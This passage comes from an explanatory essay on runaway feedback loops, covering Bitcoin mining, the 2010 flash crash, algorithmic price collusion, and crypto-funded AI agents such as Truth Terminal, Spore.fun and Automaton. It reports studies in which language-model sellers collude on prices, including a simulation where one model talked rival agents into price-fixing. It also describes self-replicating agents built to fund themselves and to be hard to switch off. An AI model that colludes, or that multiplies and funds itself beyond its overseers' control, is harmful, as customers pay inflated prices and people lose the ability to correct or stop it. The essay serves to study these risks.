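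Bitcoin also lacks the organisation that made Ethereum's upgrades possible. Its creator, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, disappeared in 2011, and no foundation has comparable influence over its plans. Bitcoin has no difficulty bomb, so mining continues if nobody acts. Its miners also have more to lose, because their chips are useless for almost anything else, whereas an Ethereum miner could sell a graphics card to someone who played video games.

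Even a large coalition may be unable to change Bitcoin. In 2017 dozens of companies and miners who controlled more than 80% of Bitcoin's computing power agreed to double the size of its blocks. Many users who ran their own copies of the software refused to accept larger blocks, and the organisers cancelled the plan that November because they feared it would split the network. Miners choose which blocks to build, but they earn nothing unless other people accept the coins. Miners therefore do not own Bitcoin, and persuading them would not be enough to end mining.

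Bitcoin therefore mostly faces two of the four obstacles to stopping a feedback loop: nobody can shut it down alone, and many of those who would have to act together would lose money by doing so. Speed and secrecy are much smaller obstacles because halvings follow a schedule, the mining difficulty is public, and large mines can't easily hide their electricity use from a power company.

Each halving cuts miners' income in half unless the price doubles, which Ammous calculates would require growth of almost 19% a year for four years. Fees are supposed to replace the subsidy, but they have hardly begun to. At the November 2026 price, fees alone would pay for about 1.2 TWh of electricity a year, less than 1% of what miners use now. Wu cites work by the economist Raphael Auer on why users may not make up the difference voluntarily. Everyone benefits from a secure network whether or not they pay,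 so each user would prefer that others pay. If fees stay low, Bitcoin's users will eventually have to accept weaker protection against attack or change the rules about how many coins miners receive. Changing the rules would break the 21 million coin limit, which many users consider untouchable.

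## Trading and pricing algorithms

Speed and secrecy make feedback loops hard to stop in markets where programs place orders and set prices, though they hardly matter in Bitcoin mining. On 6 May 2010, trading programs pushed American share prices down faster than people could react, even though everyone could see the fall. Pricing programs can keep prices a little too high for years without anyone noticing.

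### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later reconstructed the day's events. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their report.

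Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later an investment company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, name the company as Waddell & Reed.

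The company used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled. It had sold a similar amount once before, partly by hand and partly with programs that also factored in price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours on that occasion, but about 20 minutes on 6 May.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little at a time, bought many of the first contracts. By 2:41 they held about 3,300, near their usual maximum, and they began selling. The price fell 3% in four minutes. At 2:45:13, with few other buyers left, they started passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%, and the standing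 offers to buy shrank to $58 million.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard pauses the market when a cascade of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level, would move the price by more than six index points. Duffy (2010), the exchange's executive chairman, told a Senate committee that the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction. The price steadied, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the drop.

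Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell individual shares use programs that stop after a sharp price move so that staff can check what is happening. On 6 May, many of these programs stopped at about the same time, and some firms left the market altogether. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder bids as low as a penny. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, went from about $40 to one cent and back within four minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. levels.

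When individual firms paused trading that day, they withdrew their offers to buy while the selling continued. The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, which was possible because all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, whereas the same shares trade on many venues.

### Why the selling rule formed a loop

The selling program treated volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. This is reasonable on most days, because heavy trading usually means many buyers. But the program's own sales added to the volume, and so did every resale of the contracts it had sold. A simplified version of the rule is:

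contracts sold this minute = 0.09 × (unrelated trading last minute + m × contracts sold last minute)

Here m is the volume that each sold contract generates, counting the original sale and any resales. With unrelated trading of 10,000 contracts a minute, the program settles at about 990 contracts a minute if nobody resells (m = 1) and about 3,200 if m is 8. Once m exceeds about 11 (1 ÷ 0.09), each contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one further contract, so it sells faster every minute until it finishes the order.

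The regulators' staff did not estimate m, but resales were frequent. Just before the pause, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings. That ratio overstates m because these firms trade heavily with one another on any day.

This loop alone cannot explain the fall in prices. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or about 2,700 a minute. The pause did not switch the program off, and it sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, at more than twice that rate, while prices were rising.

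The pause brought buyers back. Falling prices had made them withdraw, so each sale lowered the price further and made more of them withdraw. The pause interrupted this second reinforcing loop by giving buyers time to see that nothing had happened to justify the fall.

The volume loop was also limited from the start because the program would stop after selling 75,000 contracts. Its sales didn't fund further orders, so the loop was much less dangerous than the copying agents' loop in the worked example.

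### The dispute over causes

Some dispute that the large order set off the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues cite Nanex, a market data company, which argued that the seller only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. They also cite economists who used data from Waddell & Reed and found that about half its orders were executed immediately at the best available price. Aldrich and colleagues found the regulators' explanation consistent with the full record of orders, and built a simulation in which a large sale in a nervous market produces a similar crash.

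In 2015 American authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year. Aldrich and colleagues think the crash would probably have happened without him. They observed a lopsided order book consistent with his orders, but found that imbalances so far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices.

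The role of high-frequency traders is harder to settle. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They used only the earlier days to identify 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, so that the accounts' trading during the crash could not affect the classification. They measured, second by second, how the accounts' holdings moved with the price. This relationship did not change significantly while prices were falling, although it did for the slower traders whom the paper calls market makers. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more than other investors wanted to buy.

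Earlier drafts of the paper were more critical of high-frequency traders. In 2011 Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse, and in 2014 that the traders contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. The abstract of the published version mentions only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change during the crash.

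High-frequency traders tend to take the last orders available at a given price, just before the price moves. In the three days before the flash crash of 6 May 2010, they accounted for about 55% of aggressive selling just before the price fell, compared with 34% of aggressive selling overall. On an ordinary day this costs slower traders a little money, but similar behaviour on 6 May used up orders that were already scarce. The market as a whole could break down without any of these trading programs malfunctioning or even doing anything unusual.

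There is also some doubt about whether the pause caused the recovery. The regulators' staff described it as effective, as did CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange and has an interest in its safeguard's reputation. Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause. During the crash, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the market with growing delays. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label the reports as late, and the recovery began immediately. Traders may have returned because they could finally tell which prices were out of date. The pause and the labelling came so close together that the pause may have been necessary but not enough on its own.

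### Circuit breakers after the crash

The United States had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but their thresholds were too high for the crash to trigger them. According to Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*, these breakers had halted trading only once since 1988. In June 2010 the SEC approved a narrower rule that paused trading in a single share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five, but a single mistaken trade could trigger the pause.

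In April 2013 the exchanges began to replace it with a system called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a moving band around recent prices. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* puts the band at 5% for the largest companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands at the start and end of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The market-wide breakers also became more sensitive. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% the market closes for the day.

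The new rules have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015, limit up-limit down produced nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds whose prices were hard to calculate while their component shares were also paused. In March 2020, the market-wide breakers halted trading on four days, and on two of those days the index finished well below the level at which the halt began. The spread of the coronavirus had given investors a reason to sell that a 15-minute pause could not remove.

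A circuit breaker can even create a reinforcing loop. Investors who expect a halt may sell early, while they still can, which pushes the price towards the limit and gives others a reason to sell too. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) calls this the magnet effect. In its model, prices become much more volatile as the market nears the limit, and the paper reports supporting evidence from market data.

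In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that paused the market for 15 minutes after a 5% move and closed it for the day after a 7% move. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule. In an MIT Sloan article, Chen called it "clearly not a successful experiment". However, another study of those four days, *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior*, found no magnet effect between the two limits.

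The Chicago pause avoided this problem because it was short. An investor loses almost nothing by missing five seconds of trading, so there was little reason to rush to sell before it. The exchange also measured a good quantity. A sudden gap between successive prices is direct evidence that buyers have disappeared, whereas a 7% fall over a day may only mean bad news. A circuit breaker for AI agents would need a similarly informative quantity.

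### How programs learn to keep prices high

Circuit breakers respond to sudden changes, but sellers can harm customers without causing one. If competitors all keep their prices high, each earns more than under normal competition, but any one of them can earn even more by undercutting the rest. Collusion therefore lasts only if undercutting brings a punishment that makes it unprofitable.

In an invented example, two petrol stations each earn $100 a day at a high price and $60 a day at the competitive price. A station that undercuts the other earns $150 a day until its rival reacts. If the rival cuts its price the next day and both stay at the competitive price for a week, the first station gains $50 and then loses $280. If the rival takes 30 days to notice, the first station gains $1,500 before losing the $280, so it comes out $1,220 ahead. Software that checks competitors' prices every few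 minutes removes nearly all of the gain from undercutting.

Human sellers can reach such an arrangement without discussing it. The economists Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would find it too. They simulated two competing firms and gave each a program that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program could choose among 15 prices and could see what both firms had charged in the previous period. For each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, it kept an estimate of how much profit each of its own 15 prices would eventually bring. After every period it corrected one estimate:

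new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the new situation)

The learning rate α determines how strongly the latest result counts, and δ, the weight on future profit, was 0.95. The programs often tried prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimated value. They could not exchange messages, and nobody instructed them to cooperate or punish anyone.

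The programs learned to charge prices well above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the profit under normal competition and 100% is what a single monopolist would earn from both products. The programs averaged between about 70% and 90%, depending on the learning settings. In a typical case, they averaged 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

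High prices alone would not prove collusion, because the programs might not have learned that a lower price would earn more. So the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its price too. Both then gradually raised their prices, returning to near the old level within about seven periods. In most cases, the retaliation cost the first program more than it had gained from its cut.

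The pricing programs create two feedback loops. The first is a reinforcing loop that operates while they learn. A spell of high prices raises their estimates of what high prices earn, so they choose those prices more often. Afterwards, a balancing loop pulls prices back up whenever a seller lowers them. Unlike the runaway growth that McConaghy feared, the rise in prices has a limit, because above the monopoly level the sellers would lose too many customers. But the balancing loop keeps the high price stable, and such a loop can last as long as a reinforcing one.

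The strongest reason to doubt that pricing programs learn to keep prices above the competitive level in real markets is the time it takes. The programs typically needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices daily, although a company could train its program in a simulation first. The result also depends on how the program learns. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) had similar programs work out after each period what every other price would have earned, and prices ended up close to the competitive level.

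### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in a real market. German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, and pricing software that learns from data became widely available to them in 2017. The economists did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly started to change prices more often, in smaller steps, or more quickly after a competitor's change. They treated several such shifts close together as a sign of adoption.

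Stations that adopt the software may differ from the others in ways that also affect their profits. The economists therefore used the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, because a decision made for the whole brand has little to do with conditions at one station.

In the published version, profit margins rose only at stations that had competitors nearby. In areas with two or three stations, they rose only where all of the stations had adopted the software. This pattern suggests that the software did not raise margins merely by predicting demand better, since stations without competitors and stations that adopted alone should then have benefited too. The often-quoted 28% increase for areas with two stations comes from a 2020 draft.

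The evidence is still indirect, because the economists never saw the programs. A program might also raise prices without having learned to punish rivals for cutting theirs. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that prices can rise above the usual competitive level merely because one seller reacts automatically and can change its price faster than another. The slower seller knows that the faster one will match any cut, so it has less reason to lower its price. The cause of the higher prices makes no difference to drivers, but a rule against collusion might not cover this kind of pricing.

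### Language models as sellers

Training gives language models a good deal of information about markets, so they do not need hundreds of thousands of attempts. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in a simulated market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 periods, both copies received recent prices and profits along with their own earlier notes, then updated the notes and set a price.

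The models soon charged more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate and their instructions didn't mention collusion. Some models were told to explore different prices without doing anything that would undermine profitability. Others were reminded that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales volume. A shop owner could write either instruction without intending to collude. Prices were above the competitive level with both wordings, but higher with the first. The models' notes from those runs also contained more concern about starting a price war.

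Later experiments suggest that this kind of collusion is easy to disrupt. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Keppo, Li and colleagues, found that matched open-source models charged about 22% more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10% when one model cared less about future profits than the other, and to 7% when one had access to more data. Adding competitors broke up the collusion, as did having a language model compete with a Q-learning program. Differences in model size did not, because the smaller and larger models settled into leader and follower roles. Real competitors differ in many ways at once, so experiments with two identical models probably exaggerate the risk of collusion.

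Agents can collude more easily when they can communicate. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, had models act as sellers in a simulated auction and found more coordination when the sellers could exchange messages. Some models were much more likely to collude than others. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, described a case in which several models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, persuaded its competitors to agree on common prices. This was ordinary price-fixing, and because it left a written record, an investigator would find it far more easily than collusion without communication.

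Many sellers might also consult the same model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this mathematically for two sellers using a model that its developer retrains on market results. If the model gives both sellers the same advice often enough, recommending high prices brings high profits, and retraining makes the model recommend high prices more often. If its advice varies too much, prices return to the competitive level. This is a reinforcing loop that operates through the developer, who may not know that the two sellers compete.

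There is less evidence about trading. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated investors who used reinforcement learning and had private information about a share. The programs learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, so the price revealed less of what they knew. Sometimes they did this by punishing programs that deviated, and sometimes because they had all mistakenly learned to undervalue aggressive trades. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, found that language models kept to the trading strategy in their instructions. He warns that many models with similar instructions could react in the same way at the same time. If many traders withdrew at once, they could cause another flash crash.

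### How the law treats such pricing

American and European law both prohibit agreements to fix prices, whether people or software carry them out. In 2015 an online poster seller pleaded guilty in the United States after he and his competitors agreed on prices and used software to apply them. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty requires an agreement or a concerted practice. A seller who watches competitors' prices and independently decides not to undercut them breaks neither law.

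Courts cannot sensibly order a seller to ignore what its competitors charge, so two programs that learn separately to keep prices high are probably legal, even though customers pay as much as they would under an illegal cartel.

The main American cases concern competitors who use the same software. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose program used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop the program from using competitors' confidential data when it recommends rents, and would let RealPage train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim against Las Vegas hotels because they had chosen the same pricing software independently and it did not pool their confidential information. A California law in force since January 2026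 covers pricing programs that competitors share, but not separate programs that reach the same result on their own.

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit certain kinds of pricing program, such as those that punish a competitor for cutting its price. Investigators could test a program by feeding it a simulated price cut, much as Calvano and colleagues did. Testing a program is easier than proving what a manager intended, but investigators must first have a reason to examine it.

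Pricing software that gradually raises margins poses a serious difficulty because nothing happens to prompt an investigation. A margin that rises over a year would never trip a circuit breaker designed for a 10% move in five minutes, and customers cannot see the price that competition would have produced. The sellers could change their software at any time, but they profit from leaving it alone and may not know why their margins have improved. High margins may eventually attract a new competitor, but building a petrol station takes much longer than changing a price.

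Germany has gone further than most countries by allowing its competition authority to impose remedies where competition in a market is seriously and persistently failing, even if no company has broken the law. The authority has had this power since November 2023, but it must complete an inquiry into the market before using it. The inquiry before its first case under this power, which concerns wholesale fuel prices, took almost three years.

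## Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

Truth Terminal and Spore.fun were experiments with AI agents that held cryptocurrency. Both needed people to notice them, unlike pricing software that raises margins without drawing attention. A language model writes the posts for Truth Terminal, an account on X (formerly Twitter). In October 2024, the account's wallet held more than $1 million of a token that somebody had created, inspired by those posts. Spore.fun started two months later. It gave AI agents their own tokens and let successful agents reproduce, which brought it closer than Truth Terminal to the self-sovereign agents that Qu and colleagues describe.

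### How Truth Terminal got its money

*It's AI! It's Crypto—It's Crypto Meets AI!* (Helm) describes Andy Ayrey, who made Truth Terminal, as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. Ayrey also ran Infinite Backrooms, a project in which two AI models talk to each other indefinitely. Their conversations produced a mock religion named after an obscene image from the early internet. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) explains that Ayrey then further trained Llama 70B, a model anyone can download, on his own conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus. The new model often wrote about the mock religion and about "memetic fitness", the ability of an idea to spread.

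Ayrey let the model write about almost anything, but he filtered out racism and chose which posts it would answer. Blockworks reports that he also approved its posts before they appeared.

A few months before the token existed, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen offered the account a $50,000 bitcoin grant. According to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, the model replied with an invented bitcoin address, and Ayrey had to create a real wallet so the money would not disappear. In the same exchange, the model proposed a token that only people who interacted with the account could buy. The Defiant reports that users then began replying to the account in bulk, presumably hoping to qualify, but that the replies gradually faded.

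On 10 October 2024 somebody launched a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a token on the Solana blockchain. GOAT is a memecoin, a token with no product or income behind it, whose price depends on interest in a joke or an idea. A user on X asked Truth Terminal for a Solana address and sent it some GOAT, and Truth Terminal endorsed the coin. By 20 October the price had reached $0.52, making Truth Terminal's roughly 1.93 million tokens worth just over $1 million.

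Some later descriptions give the model too much credit. Hu and Rong (2025) write in *Spore in the Wild* that Truth Terminal issued GOAT itself. But Lazar says a person created it, and CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* gives that person's Pump.fun username.

### The loop between attention and price

The loop behind GOAT had four links, and people were necessary to all of them.

| Link | What happened | Who or what did it |
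|---|---|---|
| Posts attract attention | Strange posts about a mock religion gained followers | A model wrote them; Ayrey filtered them and chose the replies |
| Attention raises the price | Readers bought GOAT in the hope of selling it for more | Speculators, with help from promotional and trading bots |
| The price makes news | Reports of an "AI millionaire" reached new readers | Journalists and users of X |
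| Holders promote the posts | Each new buyer made existing tokens more valuable | Holders, and bots that advertise memecoins |

There is some direct evidence that the posts affected the price. Lazar recounts that GOAT fell sharply when somebody noticed a spelling mistake and wrongly concluded that a human was writing the posts. Buyers were evidently paying for the story that an AI had started all this. Blockworks suggests that it gave them a reason to choose GOAT over millions of other memecoins.

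The price also affected attention. Lazar had followed Truth Terminal from the start and was getting bored with it before GOAT took off. He is only one reader, but The Defiant describes a similar pattern among other users, whose interest rose with talk of a token and then fell until GOAT appeared. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* reports that once the account could move prices, entrepreneurs tried to get it to mention their own coins.

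Combining an AI account with a coin did not always start the loop. Shortly before GOAT, somebody launched a coin in honour of another AI account, Fi, and it failed. GOAT is famous because it succeeded, so it is a poor guide to how often such loops start.

The loop also did little to expand Truth Terminal. Unlike the copying agents in the worked example, whose surpluses paid for more agents, Truth Terminal remained one account even as GOAT's price rose about 70,000-fold from its launch-day low to its peak. Lazar notes that people who tried to trick the model into sending them money were wasting their time, because it could act only through Ayrey.

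Ayrey could therefore have stopped the posts at any time, but he could not have stopped strangers from trading GOAT. He also had a financial reason to continue. According to IQ.wiki, he disclosed on 21 October that he held 1.25 million GOAT, worth more than $800,000 that week. He said he hoped to benefit from the token but would not trade it on inside knowledge.

### Who owns the money

Truth Terminal has no legal standing of its own. CryptoRank reports that Ayrey found, after a review, that he was legally responsible for its wallet and intellectual property. He set up a foundation to hold both, which can also hire staff and buy computer chips for the project. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) describes this as a short-term arrangement until Truth Terminal can become autonomous.

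The foundation's first problem was turning tokens into money. Truth Terminal's wallet also held Fartcoin, another memecoin that began with an AI chatbot's idea. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that in January 2025 Ayrey arranged a private sale of Fartcoin on condition that the buyers held the tokens "responsibly". According to ChainCatcher, Ayrey and the project's financial committee had discussed how to avoid disturbing the market. A large public sale would have lowered the price of the tokens left in the wallet.

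It is hard to say how much money is left. MDZ's column claims that the AI earned $66 million and cannot spend any of it because the law doesn't recognize such an owner. The 1.93 million GOAT from October 2024 would have been worth about $2.6 million at the peak and only about $27,000 two years later, so most of a $66 million fortune would have had to come from other tokens. The claim that nobody can spend the money is also doubtful, since Ayrey created the foundation partly to spend money on the project's behalf. He said he wanted Truth Terminal to become a "sovereign, independent entity" during 2025, but MDZ's later column says it is still in a legal vacuum.

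### How Spore.fun worked

Spore.fun added a way for money to lead to more agents. Marvin Tong and colleagues at Phala Network, a company that rents out protected computing, launched it on 25 December 2024 under the rule that only an AI may create an AI.

Hu and Rong describe the life of an agent in five steps:

1. The agent starts with a language model, a memory and a file of settings that serves as its genome.
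2. It launches a memecoin on Pump.fun and promotes the coin on X.
3. It pays for its computing from the money the coin brings in.
4. If the coin's fully diluted valuation, the price multiplied by all the tokens that will ever exist, reaches $500,000, the agent creates children with slightly altered copies of its settings.
5. If the coin misses the target within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down and its remaining money goes into a common treasury.

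The agents ran in trusted execution environments, which are sealed hardware, so people were supposed to influence them only from outside, by trading the tokens, talking to them on X and voting. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) explains that holders of a parent agent's token voted on the characteristics and purpose of that agent's children.

Spore.fun's agents were meant to evolve by natural selection. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) points out that markets and online attention, rather than a test researchers had written in advance, determined which agents succeeded. But the selection rule rewarded a high token price, which an agent could achieve by being useful, entertaining or merely lucky.

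### What happened to the agents

Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts that the original agent made between January and April 2025, all but 946 of them replies. They also traced the agents' tokens through Solana's public records and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. The blockchain records are good evidence of what happened to the tokens, but the study relies heavily on the people who changed the design to explain why they did so.

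The family grew for two generations and then shrank:

| Generation | Agents | Children per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

A population grows only while each agent has more than one child on average, and by the third generation the average was one or less. On 18 May 2025, the original agent was the only one of the 14 still running. Its token had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

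Traders known as snipers did much of the early damage. Solana's records are public, so snipers and their bots could watch the wallets that funded new launches and buy most of a child agent's tokens the moment they went on sale. Ordinary buyers got few tokens, and the new agent lost the trading that was supposed to support it. The developers responded by spreading money across seven possible launches and keeping the one that snipers had affected least, but legitimate buyers complained that this was unfair. In a later version, the agent started several launches, abandoned the suspicious ones and announced a token's address only once the early buying looked normal.

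Hu and Rong compare this contest to an evolutionary arms race. The snipers adapted, but the agents did not invent their own defences. Adaptation on the agents' side came mostly from the developers. Hu and Rong say the developers' patches were crucial to the survival of later generations, and ask whether agents that need so much protection are really evolving in the wild.

People also affected what the agents wrote. Trolls repeated an insult so often that it filled an agent's stored memory and the agent began to use it. Hu and Rong give more weight to the case of Adam and Eve, two agents with identical code. When a developer proposed letting people contribute to their children's design, Adam's account rejected the idea and Eve's welcomed it. Tong then turned the two replies into separate rules for their descendants. Hu and Rong attribute the difference in replies to about two weeks of separate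 experience on X. It could also be chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and two agents are too few to tell.

People could still control the agents despite the protected hardware. Hu and Rong report that the developers could end any agent with a kill switch. X could also limit or suspend the agents' accounts. It allowed 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number from accounts that used its developer tools, and introduced a policy against inauthentic accounts in April 2025. An agent that lost its account would have kept its wallet and processor but had no obvious way to find buyers.

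Spore.fun also did not establish that its agents could fund themselves. Hu and Rong say that the funding worked as designed, but they do not compare the agents' income with their running costs. The money came from people who hoped to resell a token, so it was closer to investment than to payment from a customer.

### What the prices show

The first GOAT figure below, a peak value of $1.3 billion, comes from Fortune (2024). CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* dates the peak to 17 November 2024, 38 days after the launch. MarketBeat's *Goatseus Maximus* is the source for the 2025 value. SPORE is the original Spore.fun agent's token, and CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun* gives its peak and latest prices.

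| Token | Date | Total value | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 17 November 2024 | $1.3 billion | – |
| GOAT | 19 December 2024 | $510 million | 61% |
| GOAT | 4 September 2025 | $78.5 million | 94% |
| GOAT | 24 October 2026 | $14.1 million | 99% |
| SPORE | 1 January 2025 | $81 million | – |
| SPORE | 18 May 2025 | $1.1 million | 98.6% |
| SPORE | 27 November 2026 | $62,000 | 99.9% |

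If attention and price reinforce each other, a token's price should rise fast, then fall fast once either one weakens. Both tokens fit that pattern, but this is only moderate evidence for the loop. Fortune notes that the whole cryptocurrency market was recovering in late 2024, which would have lifted GOAT anyway.

SPORE offers a better test. Its price peaked six days after the token appeared, so nearly all the posts Hu and Rong collected came after the peak. The agent averaged roughly 140 posts a day over those four months, and by mid-May its token had lost almost all of its value. The agent was still doing its part of the feedback loop by posting, but people had stopped buying. By late November 2026, SPORE's recorded daily trading volume was less than seven cents.

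### Why speculative loops collapse

Many new memecoins trade through a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds money and tokens and lets people exchange one for the other. In a common design, the amount of money multiplied by the number of tokens stays constant, and a token's price is the amount of money divided by the number of tokens.

Suppose a pool holds $100,000 and 100 million tokens, out of a billion in existence. Each token costs a tenth of a cent, so the whole supply is valued at $1 million. Buyers now spend $100,000. Ignoring fees, the pool then holds $200,000 and 50 million tokens, the price has quadrupled, and the supply is valued at $4 million. Purchases of $100,000 have added $3 million to the valuation, and a gain like that makes news and brings in more buyers.

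The price can fall just as quickly for the same reason. At the current price, the 950 million tokens outside the pool are worth $3.8 million, but the pool contains only $200,000. If all the holders tried to sell, they would get about $190,000 in total, and the last to sell would get almost nothing. Holders therefore have good reason to sell early if they think others are about to. Large exchanges match buyers with sellers instead of using a pool, but a few recent trades still set the price at which everyone values their tokens.

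A memecoin pays no income, so most people hold it only because they expect somebody to pay more later. If new buyers only replace those who leave, the price stays level and some disappointed holders sell. The price then falls, news coverage declines, and fewer new buyers arrive the next day. The price can't easily settle near its peak, because the demand that produced it depended on people expecting further increases.

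Memecoins have no equivalent of Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment, which rewards miners who stay when others leave. When holders sell a memecoin, its price falls, which gives the remaining holders another reason to sell. GOAT and SPORE each lost about 99% of their value without any regulator, exchange or developer having to stop them.

A collapse in the token's price does not necessarily stop the agent, which may already have saved some money. At a hypothetical running cost of $100 a day, the $114,072 in the original Spore.fun agent's wallet would have lasted just over three years, unless most of it was in the agent's own falling token. An agent could therefore keep running for a long time on the money from one brief boom, although it would need another to pay for many children.

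The collapse of one memecoin also doesn't remove the incentive to create another. People who launch a coin and sell early can profit even if everyone who buys later loses money, and they can use Pump.fun to launch a new one.

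## Agents that must pay for their own computing

Truth Terminal and Spore.fun got their money from speculators. In 2026 two start-ups, Conway Research and iLands, released agents that were supposed to pay for their own computing with money earned from customers. Such agents could multiply without their makers' help only if they met both conditions of the argument, funding themselves and copying themselves faster than people removed them.

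### Conway's Automaton

In February 2026, Conway Research released Automaton, an open-source template for an agent that has its own wallet and is meant to pay for its own computing. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* presents it as an answer to the bills that people were running up with OpenClaw, an agent program that had become popular a few weeks earlier. At set intervals, OpenClaw's "heartbeat" runs an AI model that checks for work and does it. Each heartbeat uses paid computing, so an agent left on overnight can cost its owner a lot.

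An Automaton agent pays in stablecoins, tokens whose issuers try to keep them worth one dollar each. It can buy servers and access to AI models from Conway Cloud, the company's own marketplace, which doesn't require an account or proof of identity. At each heartbeat, the program checks the wallet and the task list. The agent spends less when the balance is low, and the heartbeat stops when the balance reaches zero. A profitable agent can set up a copy and give it starting money.

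The size of that gift determines how long a copy has to find a paying customer. In the earlier example, an agent cost $2 a day to run and a copy cost $10. If the whole $10 is starting money, the copy has five days. A larger gift would give it more time, but the parent would take longer to save up for each copy.

Spending less can also backfire. Suppose an agent's server costs 50 cents a day, and each heartbeat costs two cents and brings in three cents on average. With a heartbeat every 15 minutes, the agent makes 46 cents a day in profit. If a run of bad luck drains its wallet and it cuts back to one heartbeat an hour, it loses 26 cents a day, because it no longer earns enough to pay for the server. Cutting back only helps an agent whose heartbeats lose money, and that agent will still run out of money eventually unless it finds better work.

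The shutdown rule can affect behaviour in two ways without changing the AI model itself. The model can read the agent's balance and act on it, and over time agents that lose money disappear while profitable ones leave copies.

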